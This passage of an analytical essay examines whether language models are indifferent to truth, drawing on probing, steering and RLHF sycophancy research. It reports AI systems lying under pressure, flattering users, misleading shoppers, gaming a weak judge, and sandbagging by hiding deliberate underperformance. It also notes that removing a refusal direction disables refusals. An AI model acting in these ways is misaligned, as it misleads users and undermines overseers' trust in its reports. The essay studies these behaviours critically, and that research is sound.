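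The researchers then gave the model a prewritten conversation in which an assistant explains the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. Basic facts mostly stayed on the correct side of the direction, but true and false answers to questions about the conversation's topic switched sides. The model had not written this conversation, so the reversal did not depend on its own earlier answers. A science fiction story presented as fiction had a much weaker effect.

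Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model takes on a role that the conversation sets up. They also report that steering along the same direction can have very different effects at different points in a conversation. If so, a state that pushes answers towards the truth at the start of a chat may later push them towards whatever an assistant in that role would claim. Such a state would meet the standard of use but would not reliably make the answers more truthful.

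### Features that respond to familiar names

Models might decline questions about obscure subjects without assessing the particular claim. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Javier Ferrando and colleagues looked for internal features that would explain this habit. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break a model's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at any one time. In Google's Gemma 2 models, they found some features that became active at the names of athletes, films, cities and songs the model could recall facts about, and others that became active at names it could not recall facts about.

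Strengthening the feature for unknown names made the chat model decline questions about well-known subjects. Strengthening the feature for known names made it invent details about unknown ones instead of declining. The evidence that the model uses these features is clearer than it is for most truth directions, because steering them changed whether the model answered at all.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers used circuit tracing, which builds a more readable approximation of a model and follows how features in it affect one another. They found features that favour declining to answer and are active by default when someone asks a question. A familiar name activates other features that suppress them. The model therefore answers that Michael Jordan played basketball but declines to answer about Michael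 Batkin, an invented name. When the researchers intervened on these features, the model answered that Batkin played chess.

The mechanism can also fail without any intervention. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Anthropic's explanation is that the model recognised his name, which suppressed its tendency to decline even though it could not recall a suitable paper.

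These features are mixed evidence for the objection. They show that an internal state can control whether a model answers, and that this state roughly tracks whether the model is likely to be right. But the state responds largely to the name in the question rather than to the truth of the claim the model is about to make. In the Karpathy case, for example, the name was familiar and the model made a false claim.

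### When the probe is right and the answer is wrong

If internal truth representations fully controlled the output, a probe would rarely find the correct answer when the model gave a wrong one. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) compared probes with outputs in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. For each question, they checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to a right answer or a wrong one, and trained a probe to choose between the two from the model's internal activity. The table gives the results for GPT-J; guessing would score about 50%.

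| Questions | Model's output (% correct) | Probe (% correct) | Both combined (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions from web searches | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| School science | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| True and false claims | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

The probe was more accurate than the output each time, by more than 20 percentage points on true and false claims. Liu and colleagues tested whether this was because the model had the right answer but gave another, as a liar would. They looked at how confident the probe and the output were when they disagreed. A case resembled lying if the probe was confident of the right answer and the output was confident of a wrong one. Only the true and false claims produced many such cases, and the probe also made many errors of its own on those claims.

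Most disagreements between the probe and the output had more ordinary explanations. Often the output was wrong with high confidence while the probe's confidence was low, so the probe did better mainly because it was better calibrated. Sometimes the probe and the output did well on different questions, which explains why combining them gave the best results in science. It also means the output reflected some information that the probe missed. Researchers therefore can't treat the probe as a measure of the model's real opinion and use it to check whether an answer is honest.

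The comparison also favours the probe because it learns from thousands of labelled examples, while the model answers without any. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its output did better than a probe of the original model on two of the three question sets. Further training can evidently close much of the gap between output and probe, either by connecting existing information to the output or by teaching the model the task.

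In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Hadas Orgad and colleagues gave stronger evidence that models leave information unused. They found that information about whether an answer is correct is concentrated at the answer's tokens, and that probes on those tokens detect errors better than earlier probes did. In some cases, a model's activity pointed to the correct answer even though the model consistently generated a wrong one. Calibration alone does not explain these cases.

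In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) looked for the same kind of gap in a medical task and tried to close it. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 400 patient descriptions, 144 of which involved a danger that needed action, such as an overdose. The model's answers flagged 45% of the dangerous cases and wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless ones. A probe for danger had an AUROC of 0.982.

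The paper reports a gap of 53 percentage points, but it gets that figure by subtracting the share of dangers flagged from an AUROC, which is a different measure. It is fairer to compare the two at the same false-alarm rate. With an AUROC of 0.982, the probe could catch at least 88% of the dangerous cases while wrongly flagging 16% of the harmless ones, so a large gap remains.

However, the probe may have succeeded partly by detecting where a case came from rather than whether it was dangerous. A doctor wrote 132 of the 144 dangerous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that only distinguished these two sources would have an AUROC of 0.83.

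To close the gap, Basu and colleagues compared the model's activity in the dangerous cases it had caught and in those it had missed, then steered the model along the difference. At the highest strength, this corrected 19 of the 79 misses but undid 4 of the 65 correct detections. At a tenth of that strength, it corrected 5 misses, fewer than the 7 corrected by steering in a random direction. In another test, they used a sparse autoencoder to find 3,695 features whose activity differed between dangerous cases and others. Amplifying the top twenty changed none of the results, but neither did amplifying random features, so the method may have been too weak to affect the output.

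This experiment concerned danger rather than truth, but it shows that a probe can read information from a model much more reliably than an intervention can use that information to change the output. The probe separated the cases almost perfectly, yet the best intervention left three-quarters of the misses uncorrected. This does not rule out other ways of making the unused information affect the output. Adding one fixed direction at one layer is a crude intervention, and further training can adjust every layer.

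The possible explanations have different consequences for the objection. If an answer is wrong because the model is overconfident, the model's truth states may still guide the answer, but badly. If the answer and the probe draw on different information, the answer may depend on the truth in a way that the probe does not measure. The third premise fails only when the model's internal activity reliably identifies the right answer and the output does not depend on it, and then only for those answers.

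### What post-training changes inside the model

According to the objection, developers train models to be accurate. Post-training could do this by creating internal states that track truth, or by connecting existing states of that kind to the model's answers. The evidence is indirect, but it favours the second possibility.

Pretraining alone can create truth states, as Ying and colleagues found in models without post-training. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) showed one way this can happen in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. They trained a one-layer toy language model on text in which true statements tended to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside other false ones. The model quickly memorised individual facts, then much more slowly developed a direction that separated true from false, which improved its predictions.

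In such a model, the truth state helps predict the text by indicating what kind of text it is. After several false statements, the best prediction is another false statement, so a working truth state makes the model better at continuing the errors. If real models learn truth states in the same way, post-training has to change what those states do so that the model gives true answers even after false text.

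Du and colleagues compared models before and after post-training and found that the truth direction hardly changed. The table shows how strongly they could steer TRUE or FALSE verdicts in Llama-3.1-8B, measured by the effect defined earlier. In the last column, they steered the chat version with the pretrained version's direction.

| Statements about | Pretrained version, own direction | Chat version, own direction | Chat version, pretrained direction |
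|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish words | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Animals | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Chemical elements | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| General facts | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The direction found in the pretrained version worked as well in the chat version as the chat version's own direction. The pretrained version's verdicts were also about as easy to steer as the chat version's, so on this task the internal state was already connected to the verdict before post-training. The same may not hold for ordinary answers, because the prompts contained worked examples that showed both versions how to label statements.

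Post-training kept the old representations of facts but also added new ones that the pretrained version could not use. When Du and colleagues copied activity about particular facts from the pretrained version into the chat version, it almost always had the same effect as in the pretrained version. Copying in the other direction often failed.

Post-training changed refusal much more. Du and colleagues found a direction that controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, such as one for instructions to make explosives. The chat version of Llama refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing the refusal direction found in the chat version cut this to 1%, but removing the one found in the pretrained version cut it only to 95%. Refusing a dangerous request differs from admitting ignorance, so this does not show that post-training creates the states behind "I don't know". Ferrando and colleagues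 have more direct evidence about those states. They found their features for known and unknown names with sparse autoencoders trained on the pretrained model. The same features controlled whether the chat model declined to answer, so post-training had apparently put an existing signal to a new use.

Post-training also affects confidence, but the cause is less clear. Du and colleagues examined neurons that make a model's probabilities more or less spread out without changing which token is most likely. These neurons were largely the same in the base and post-trained versions, so they do not explain why chat models express different levels of confidence from base models.

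If post-training mostly connects existing states to answers, the objection is only slightly weaker. On the view that selection gives a system its functions, a state's function depends on whether training selected it for its effect on the accuracy of answers. Training can do this even if the state first arose for predicting text. But post-training can also connect a state to the wrong behaviour or weaken a useful connection. A possible example is the shift that Ying and colleagues found in how chat models represent sycophantic answers, which they suggest helps explain why these models are more sycophantic than pretrained ones.

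None of these experiments isolates factuality training, which the objection relies on. Du and colleagues compared pretrained models with versions that had been through general post-training, which teaches conversation, style and safety as well as accuracy. A direct test would steer the same truth states in a model before and after factuality training, as it answers open questions, and measure whether steering changes the accuracy of its answers more after the training.

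## Training pressures that pull answers away from the truth

Post-training rewards a model for several things, including accuracy, helpfulness and the approval of the people who rate its answers. On most questions, raters like the true answer best, so a model's true answers to these questions reveal little about how much its answers depend on truth rather than approval. Questions on which a false answer would please someone more are more informative.

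### How a slight preference for agreement grows

Sycophancy is agreeing with or pleasing the user at the expense of accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how training on human preferences can have this effect. Suppose a user writes, "I think you can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon." One answer agrees and another corrects the mistake, and 60% of raters prefer the one that agrees. A standard reward model converts such preferences into scores with the formula

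$$\text{share preferring } A \text{ to } B = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

where r is the reward for each answer and σ is the same function as in the DPO loss. A share of 60% requires a difference of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, so the pleasing false answer earns 0.41 more than the true one.

Training then shifts probability towards the answers with higher rewards. In an idealised version, the new probability of an answer y is

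$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{\gamma r(y)}}{Z}$$

Here γ is the strength of the training and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the model agreed with the user 30% of the time before training, the formula gives these results.

| Strength of training (γ) | Agreement if 60% of raters prefer it (%) | Agreement if 40% of raters prefer it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 |
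| 1 | 39 | 22 |
| 5 | 76 | 5 |
| 10 | 96 | 1 |

A mild preference among raters for a false answer can therefore lead the model to give that answer almost every time. The same training almost eliminates the false answer if raters lean slightly against it.

The effect also depends on how often the model agreed with users before training. If it had agreed only once in a thousand times, training at strength 5 would raise that rate to less than 1%. A model that already answers such questions firmly, whatever the user believes, has little sycophancy for training to amplify.

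Whether training favours agreement or correction depends on how strongly raters prefer each answer, as well as on which answer wins more comparisons. Suppose raters prefer agreement by 55% to 45% in nine comparisons out of ten, but prefer the correction by 95% to 5% in the tenth, where the falsehood is glaring. The average reward then slightly favours correction, because the one strong preference outweighs the nine mild ones.

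Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief to each, and generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers received a higher average score. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others.

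This is good evidence for the mechanism, though the 30% to 40% figure may not apply to commercial chatbots, whose reward models are private. The researchers also generated the answers for the first test by instructing the model to agree or disagree, so those answers may differ from the ones it would write without that instruction.

Raters may favour answers that agree with the user because agreement seems kinder or more supportive. They may also share the user's misconception and reward a false answer because they believe it is true. Shapira and colleagues suspect that shared misconceptions are a bigger problem when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, but they did not test this.

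They also derive a correction, which subtracts a penalty from the reward when the model agrees with a user's false belief. In the example, a penalty of 0.41 would cancel the raters' preference and keep agreement at 30%. But developers can apply the penalty only if they can tell which users are mistaken, and preventing sycophancy from growing doesn't remove any that the model already had.

### The argument that approval is indifferent to truth

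*The Polite Liar* goes further, arguing that training on approval pushes the model neither towards truth nor away from it, because raters reward a confident manner and mark down answers that hedge or refuse. The paper calls this structural indifference. It requires no intention to deceive, because it is a property of the reward.

One of its examples is a chatbot with no access to a clock. Asked for the time in Tokyo, it answered 3:47 p.m., which looks more helpful than admitting ignorance. It didn't admit that it couldn't know the time until the user challenged it.

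The paper also points out that good calibration does not prevent this problem. A model might assign a 70% probability to each of 50 answers and get 35 of them right, yet state all 50 without qualification. Its probabilities would be accurate, but its users would have no warning about the 15 errors.

The argument explains why raters might encourage confident guessing, but the results of Shapira and colleagues contradict its claim that the reward ignores truth. On most of their prompts, the reward models scored corrections higher on average than agreement with a falsehood. Even so, across the full set of prompts, a model trained with RLHF was more sycophantic than the version without that training. The evidence supports the narrower claim that approval rewards truth to the extent that raters recognise and value it.

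A defender of *The Polite Liar* could reply that raters reward a true answer only because it impresses them. The model would then resemble Frankfurt's speaker who gets the facts right only when a mistake might expose him. But the defender would have to drop the claim that truth doesn't affect the reward, and argue instead that it affects the reward for the wrong reason.

### A shopping assistant trained to please

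In *Machine Bullshit*, Kaiqu Liang and colleagues studied a setting in which customers could not check what a model told them. The model helped a customer choose among three products. The customer could see only the prices, but the model also had a list of features. The customer asked for a particular feature, and the researchers varied whether the list showed that the cheapest product had it, showed that the product lacked it, or left it out.

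One study compared small Llama models before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

| Information in the assistant's list | Claimed the feature before RLHF (%) | Claimed the feature after RLHF (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5 | 97.8 |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9 | 84.5 |
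| Feature absent | 11.8 | 67.9 |

In one case, a customer wanted a microwave with a quick-start button, but the list of microwaves did not specify whether the cheapest model had one. The assistant pointed this out before RLHF, but afterwards it told the customer that all three microwaves had the button and recommended the cheapest.

After training, the assistant's claims still depended on the facts, but much less than before. It claimed the feature 30 percentage points more often when the feature was present than when it was absent, compared with 76 points before training.

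To measure this loss, the researchers introduced what they call the Bullshit Index, which compares a model's claims with its own estimates of what is true. They asked the model a separate multiple-choice question about each product and took the probability it gave to "yes" as its internal belief. The index is

$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r|, \qquad r = \frac{\mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}}{\sigma_p}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

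where μ_yes and μ_no are the average beliefs for statements that the model claimed were true and false, σ_p is the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and q is the share of statements it claimed were true. The number r is a correlation, so it lies between −1 and 1.

Suppose a model's beliefs about four statements are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Pattern | Claims about the four statements | r | Index |
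|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | true, true, false, false | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Lying | false, false, true, true | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| Indifferent | true, false, false, true | 0 | 1 |

A consistent liar gets the same low score as a sincere speaker, because the claims of both depend on what they believe. This follows Frankfurt's distinction between lying and bullshit.

After RLHF, the index rose by 0.285. The models' claims to customers changed more than their answers to the separate belief questions did, which suggests that training made them less likely to report the information rather than less able to use it.

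However, the index can rise without any increase in indifference. Suppose a speaker assigns ten statements probabilities of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. If he asserts those he thinks more likely true than false and denies the rest, his index is 0.13. If he instead asserts every statement with a probability above 0.1, his index rises to 0.48, although his beliefs still determine all his claims. RLHF might similarly have made the assistant more willing to say "yes". The index can't distinguish that change from the assistant's claims becoming less dependent on its beliefs.

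The index also treats a model's answer to a multiple-choice question as its belief. This answer is another output, and a correlation between two outputs does not show that one guides the other. The researchers caution that token probabilities may not capture all of a model's uncertainty, and that the index currently suits only fairly simple tasks.

The index can also miss paltering, which misleads people with statements that are literally true. For example, an assistant might praise a fund's past returns and leave out its high risks. A model that only paltered could score close to zero on the index, since each of its explicit claims would match its belief. Paltering became more common after RLHF, and the associated harm to customers' choices nearly doubled.

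The paper also gives scores of 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o on a different set of conversations, which would mean almost total indifference to the truth. These scores are weak evidence, partly because they cover only conversations in which the product had a known flaw. A well-informed model would have nearly the same belief in every conversation, so its claims would have little variation in belief to follow. The scores also don't match the published correlations. For GPT-4o-mini, the paper lists a correlation of −0.48, which by its formula would give an index of 0.52 rather than 0.952.

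### What models claim when someone wants a falsehood

The shopping experiment tested models trained to please customers, whereas *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested 30 widely used models as their developers had released them. For each of about 1,500 factual claims, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, the researchers asked a model neutral questions several times. If its answers were consistent, they counted them as its belief. They then gave the model a task that created a reason to state something false, such as writing a press statement that the true figure would undermine. They counted the model's statement as a lie if it contradicted its belief.

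Among ten prominent models from early 2025 or earlier, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Models also often gave evasive answers, which did not count as lies. None of the leading models stated its belief openly in more than 46% of cases.

Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). So a model can know more without becoming more likely to state what it would otherwise affirm. Ren and colleagues infer that honesty depends more on design decisions and fine-tuning than on the abilities a model gains in pretraining.

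"Lie" may be too strong a word for some of these results. In the benchmark described in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), some prompts ask outright for disinformation, others ask the model to continue a draft that contains falsehoods, and others supply the facts privately while encouraging a false account. A model that complies may be following instructions, as a speechwriter does when drafting a false statement for a client. The researchers wrote the intention to mislead into the scenarios and did not test whether the model had one.

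### Whether giving way shows indifference

People also say false things under pressure. A guest who praises his host's terrible cooking may care a good deal about truth but care more about kindness that evening. So even many false answers do not prove indifference to truth. Frankfurt's test is whether a statement's falsity counts at all against making it, even if other considerations outweigh it.

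By that standard, the shopping assistant was not wholly indifferent to the truth after RLHF, because it still claimed absent features less often than present ones. But comparing it with people may make it look more concerned with truth than it is. In the idealised formula, if the reward favours a false answer, stronger training raises that answer's probability towards 100%. The remaining influence of truth may be left over from earlier training, and continued training for satisfaction might remove it. A concern for truth that survives only because training stopped early is much weaker than the man's, which would persist however many dinners he attended.

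Another reply is that a model that asserts something it represents as false resembles a liar more than a bullshitter. The benchmark results offer some support, since models under pressure contradicted answers they gave consistently without it. Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o afterwards, in a way meant to remove the pressure, whether its statement had been honest, and its answers matched their classification 83.6% of the time.

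In the shopping experiment, when the list showed that a feature was absent, the assistant had information that contradicted its claim, as a liar does. When the list gave no information about the feature, the assistant claimed it anyway, which is closer to bullshit. RLHF increased false assurances in both situations, and somewhat more when the information was missing.

A model that has the right information may still not represent its statement as false while making it. The neutral questions in the benchmark come from separate exchanges, and a different prompt can change the model's internal activity. Ying and colleagues found that probes for ordinary truth barely detected sycophantic answers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model represents each one as false in the usual way and states it anyway. The comparison with lying therefore fits some false answers given under pressure,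 but researchers have not shown that it fits sycophancy in general.

### Rewarding honesty separately

If answers drift from the truth because a single reward combines truth with other aims, developers can try rewarding honesty separately. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answered, the researchers instructed it to list what the answer should have achieved, assess whether it had, and describe any uncertainties. A separate reward model scored this confession only for honesty, and admitting a failure could not lower the reward for the original answer.

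In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. The share of violations it concealed depends on how often it broke its instructions. If it did so half the time, it concealed about one violation in eleven, but if it did so only 10% of the time, it concealed almost half. Since the tests aimed to provoke violations, the true share may be closer to one in eleven.

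Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why honesty might earn more reward than lying even when the judge is easy to fool. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of passing the tests with a trick, so the trick earns more reward. In its confession, denying the trick might also fool the judge half the time, but an admission with evidence is easy to verify and might succeed 90% of the time, so honesty earns more.

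The OpenAI researchers tested this with a weak judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences of specified lengths, and it learned to put "(12)" after sentences that did not contain twelve words. The judge became worse at detecting failures in the answers as training went on, but the model's confessions became more accurate. By the end, the model admitted nearly all its failures, even though an equally weak judge was scoring the confessions.

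This result shows that a model can have information about a failure that its answer conceals, and that training can lead the model to disclose it. This supports the objection's claim that models have such information and can use it. It is weaker evidence of a concern for truth, because the researchers' explanation is that the model confesses when confessing is the easiest way to earn the reward. That incentive may disappear when a denial is harder to disprove. An admission can point to the faulty sentence, but checking a denial may take as much work as checking the whole answer.

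Confessions also miss errors that the model doesn't detect. OpenAI reports that most failures to confess came from confusion, for example over ambiguous instructions. Barak and colleagues add that a model might honestly answer what the confession asks without revealing problems that nobody thought to ask about. In a later training run, confessions improved on most tests but appeared to get worse on one about deliberate underperformance. The model often admitted giving wrong answers without admitting that it did so to avoid a high score that would have stopped its release.

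The larger limitation is that the confession doesn't change the original answer, so a user who reads only that answer still gets the false word counts. *Split Personality Training* (2026) separates the two completely. It puts the honest reporter in an add-on that is switched off while the model writes its main answer, so training the reporter cannot change that answer. In both cases the model shows some sensitivity to truth, but users cannot rely on its answers unless the honest reports change them.

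Main answers also appear to have improved. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 95.4% for honesty on the MASK benchmark, matching the best earlier Claude models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's equivalent score in early 2025 was 73.4%, if the scoring method is the same. This large increase counts against the idea that post-training inevitably teaches models to say whatever someone wants. But the original method gives full credit for evading the question, so part of the gain may come from models declining to answer more often. Developers could also train on prompts similar to the benchmark's 1,000 public examples.

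The benchmark does not cover the ordinary pressure of a user who is simply mistaken. On a separate test of honesty about false premises, the same model scored 80.0%. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes sycophancy as markedly improved over the previous version, with a reservation about "wet blanket" responses. A model that discouraged every user would be no more sensitive to the truth than one that flattered them all. To show an improvement in truth-sensitivity, a test therefore has to check that the model agrees with users who are right and corrects those who are wrong.

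A good result under one kind of pressure cannot establish how a model behaves under others. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures in its own alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings. The 2026 results support the claim that developers can make truth outweigh some competing aims in a model's main answers, but not yet the claim that truth outweighs approval wherever the two conflict.

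## What it means for an answer to depend on the facts

The objection's fourth premise is that a system is not indifferent to truth if its answers would have differed had the facts differed. But facts can differ in several ways, and a model's answer may change in some of these cases but not in others.

### Nozick's two conditions

Nozick proposed that knowledge requires two conditions beyond true belief. In situations close to the actual one, the person would not believe the claim if it were false, and would believe it if it were true. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophical Explanations* points out that a belief that is true by accident fails the first condition, because in some close situation the claim is false and the person still believes it.

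To apply the conditions to a language model, we can replace what a person believes with what the model answers. Let p be a claim, such as "Malabo is the capital of Equatorial Guinea", and let A(p) mean that the model gives p as its answer when someone asks. The conditions become

$$\neg p \;\Box\!\!\rightarrow\; \neg A(p) \qquad\text{and}\qquad p \;\Box\!\!\rightarrow\; A(p)$$

The symbol ¬ means "not", and the boxed arrow means "if the first were so, the second would be so". Philosophers call the first condition sensitivity and the second adherence. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would satisfy sensitivity for every claim but fail adherence. Because chatbot output is partly random, "would" has to mean "would usually", unless we use a probabilistic measure.

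Nozick also required the method to stay the same. In his example, a grandmother sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he were ill, the family would tell her that he was well, so she would believe it either way. She still knows that he is well, because she found out by looking at him.

A language model's method is less obvious. If the method includes training, a different fact could have led to different training texts and so to a different model. If it is only the finished model, the training texts stay the same. The text in the conversation can also change or stay the same. These choices give three readings of "if the facts were different".

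In January 2026, President Teodoro Obiang issued a decree replacing Malabo as Equatorial Guinea's capital with Ciudad de la Paz, a new city on the mainland, according to Swissinfo's *Guinea Ecuatorial designa la Ciudad de la Paz como nueva capital administrativa*. allAfrica's *Guinée Equatoriale* reported that state bodies had a year to move. Suppose a model's training texts end in mid-2025 and it has no search engine. The table shows what it would probably answer about the capital.

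| How the facts or the evidence differ | Probable answer |
|---|---|
| The capital had always been Bata, another city, and texts had always named Bata | Bata |
| The president moves the capital after the model's training | Malabo |
| A user pastes the decree into the conversation | Ciudad de la Paz |

### If the capital had always been different

If Bata had always been the capital of Equatorial Guinea, atlases and news reports would have named Bata, and pretraining would have made "Bata" the model's most likely answer. Researchers can't change history to check this, but they can test whether the answer depends on the texts.

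Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. As this number rose from 10 to 10,000, the accuracy of BLOOM-176B, a large open model, rose from 25% to above 55%. To test whether the documents caused the difference, they trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell substantially on the sampled questions that originally had many relevant documents. People who could read background text did best on the questions with few relevant documents, so those questions were not simply harder.

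Later work found similar patterns. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked the references against databases. For 16 of the models, they fitted the formula

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(\alpha \log_{10} P + \beta \log_{10} S + \gamma)$$

P is the number of internal settings in the model, and S is the number of published works on the topic, a rough measure of how much training text covers it. As before, σ gives a number between 0 and 1, and the other three letters are constants chosen to fit the data. P and S alone explained 60% of the variation in quality. *LMEnt* (2025) found that the number of passages mentioning both a subject and an answer predicted accuracy better than the subject's popularity did.

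These results concern adherence. A model can fail to state a true claim because too few texts recorded it. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counted mentions of 215 countries and territories in one model's training text and found that a few, such as the United States and France, appeared very often, while most appeared far less often.

Deleting documents shows that a model needs them to answer correctly, but not what it would answer if they consistently named another city. Krestnikov (2026) came closer to testing this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, training small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in some training sets and followed one consistent false rule in others.

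He measured the model's preference for the correct solution by

$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}$$

The sum covers every wrong solution that the error process could have produced, because comparing the correct solution with only one wrong solution can make a model that merely copies frequencies appear to prefer truth. Suppose such a model gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each of ten wrong ones 0.05. The correct solution is ten times as likely as any single wrong one, but its share of the total is still 0.5, so the model has no preference for truth.

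When the errors in the training texts were random, a model with 86 million parameters preferred the correct version in 59% of comparisons. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, that share fell to about 49%, and it stayed near 50% in models up to 36 times as large. When the false rule appeared in 80% of the texts, the model preferred it in 90% of comparisons. Krestnikov also changed every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo" in Wikipedia paragraphs, and again the models showed no preference for the original.

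He makes no claim about commercial models, which are far larger, and his models did favor the truth over one consistent false rule of a different design. But the results suggest that pretraining filters out errors that vary unpredictably and does little to remove errors that are consistent with one another. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) adds that more pretraining does not steadily help models distinguish surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year, from claims that only sound true.

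For a country's capital, this supports the objection. If the capital had been different, diplomats, mapmakers and residents would have written consistently about the other city, and the model would have learned its name. But the model's answer is connected to the fact only through those writers. When writers repeat an error, such as the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, the model's answer depends on the texts and hardly at all on the fact.

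### If the texts change but the facts do not

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) separated the two by changing the texts but not the facts. They chose 24 falsehoods, including that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each falsehood, a language model wrote 40,000 documents that treated it as true, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers added an equal number of ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open chat model, to predict the text.

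The training changed more than the answers to direct questions. When the researchers asked for code for a smart oven or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, models trained this way usually relied on the falsehood. Most kept to it even when the researchers told them their training had included something false, and when another model argued against it for four turns. Models that had only received the falsehood in their instructions often abandoned it. A third method edited the link between a subject and a fact inside the model, for example to connect France with Rome instead of Paris. These edits rarely affected related tasks.

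The documents worked less well for claims that conflict with basic knowledge. One model learned the false law that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, not the square. It used this law in physics problems but identified it as false when asked to find errors in a text.

Slocum and colleagues also applied a truth probe, trained on ordinary statements, to the implanted claims. It mostly classified the implanted falsehoods as true and the original truths as false, except for the most implausible claims. In a stricter test on a smaller model, they trained probes to separate implanted falsehoods from truths. These probes detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones. So the internal states that the objection relies on can match the texts rather than the facts, just as the answers do.

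The experiment also gives the objection some support. When enough texts changed, the answers, the inferences from them and the internal states often changed together. One would hope for this kind of thorough change if the facts had been different and the texts had reported them.

The experiment does not fully reproduce that case, because the new documents contradict everything else the model has learned about the subject. If Bata had always been the capital, texts about embassies and ministries would have placed them there too, and no training text would have conflicted with "Bata". *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) makes this point about tests that move the United Kingdom from Europe to Oceania. A model's resistance to an implanted falsehood comes from its other training texts, which may have recorded many facts correctly.

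### If the capital changes after training

A president's decree does not alter a finished model, so without a new source of information, the model from mid-2025 names Malabo both before and after the change. Its training texts may mention the new city, since Obiang's project dates from 2008, and the model might add that the government plans to move. It would have added the same thing if Obiang had abandoned the plan in December.

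*Time Present and Time Past* (2026) describes a test built from dated reports by the World Health Organization and two cloud-computing services. Accuracy dropped by 6% to 31% on facts that had changed. Models often gave an outdated answer in their own words but chose the current one from a list, so some of them evidently had the newer information and did not use it.

*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) studied this with 8,746 changes of office-holder between 2010 and 2024. According to the summary in *ViAdminShift* (2026), four open models preferred the older name in 4.1% to 10.3% of the cases where they could recover the newer one. Adding a line with the date restored the newer name in 61% to 81% of those cases. A model trained after January 2026 could make the same mistake about the capital, because its training texts would contain decades of references to Malabo and only a few months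 of references to Ciudad de la Paz.

Unlike an invented answer, an outdated one reflects something that was once true. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that named Thomas Tuchel when asked who would coach the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026. Tuchel had once held the job, but he left in December 2020, so the answer was already out of date when the model's training texts ended in September 2022.

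Whether such an answer meets Nozick's sensitivity condition depends on how easily the fact could have changed. Suppose someone had asked a model for the capital of Equatorial Guinea in December 2025, when it was still Malabo. In a very close alternative situation, Obiang had already signed the decree a few weeks earlier, making "Malabo" false. The model would still have answered "Malabo", so its correct answer was not sensitive. There was no comparable plan to move France's capital from Paris. The closest situation in which Paris is not the capital may be one where history went differently long ago, and then the training texts would have been different too.

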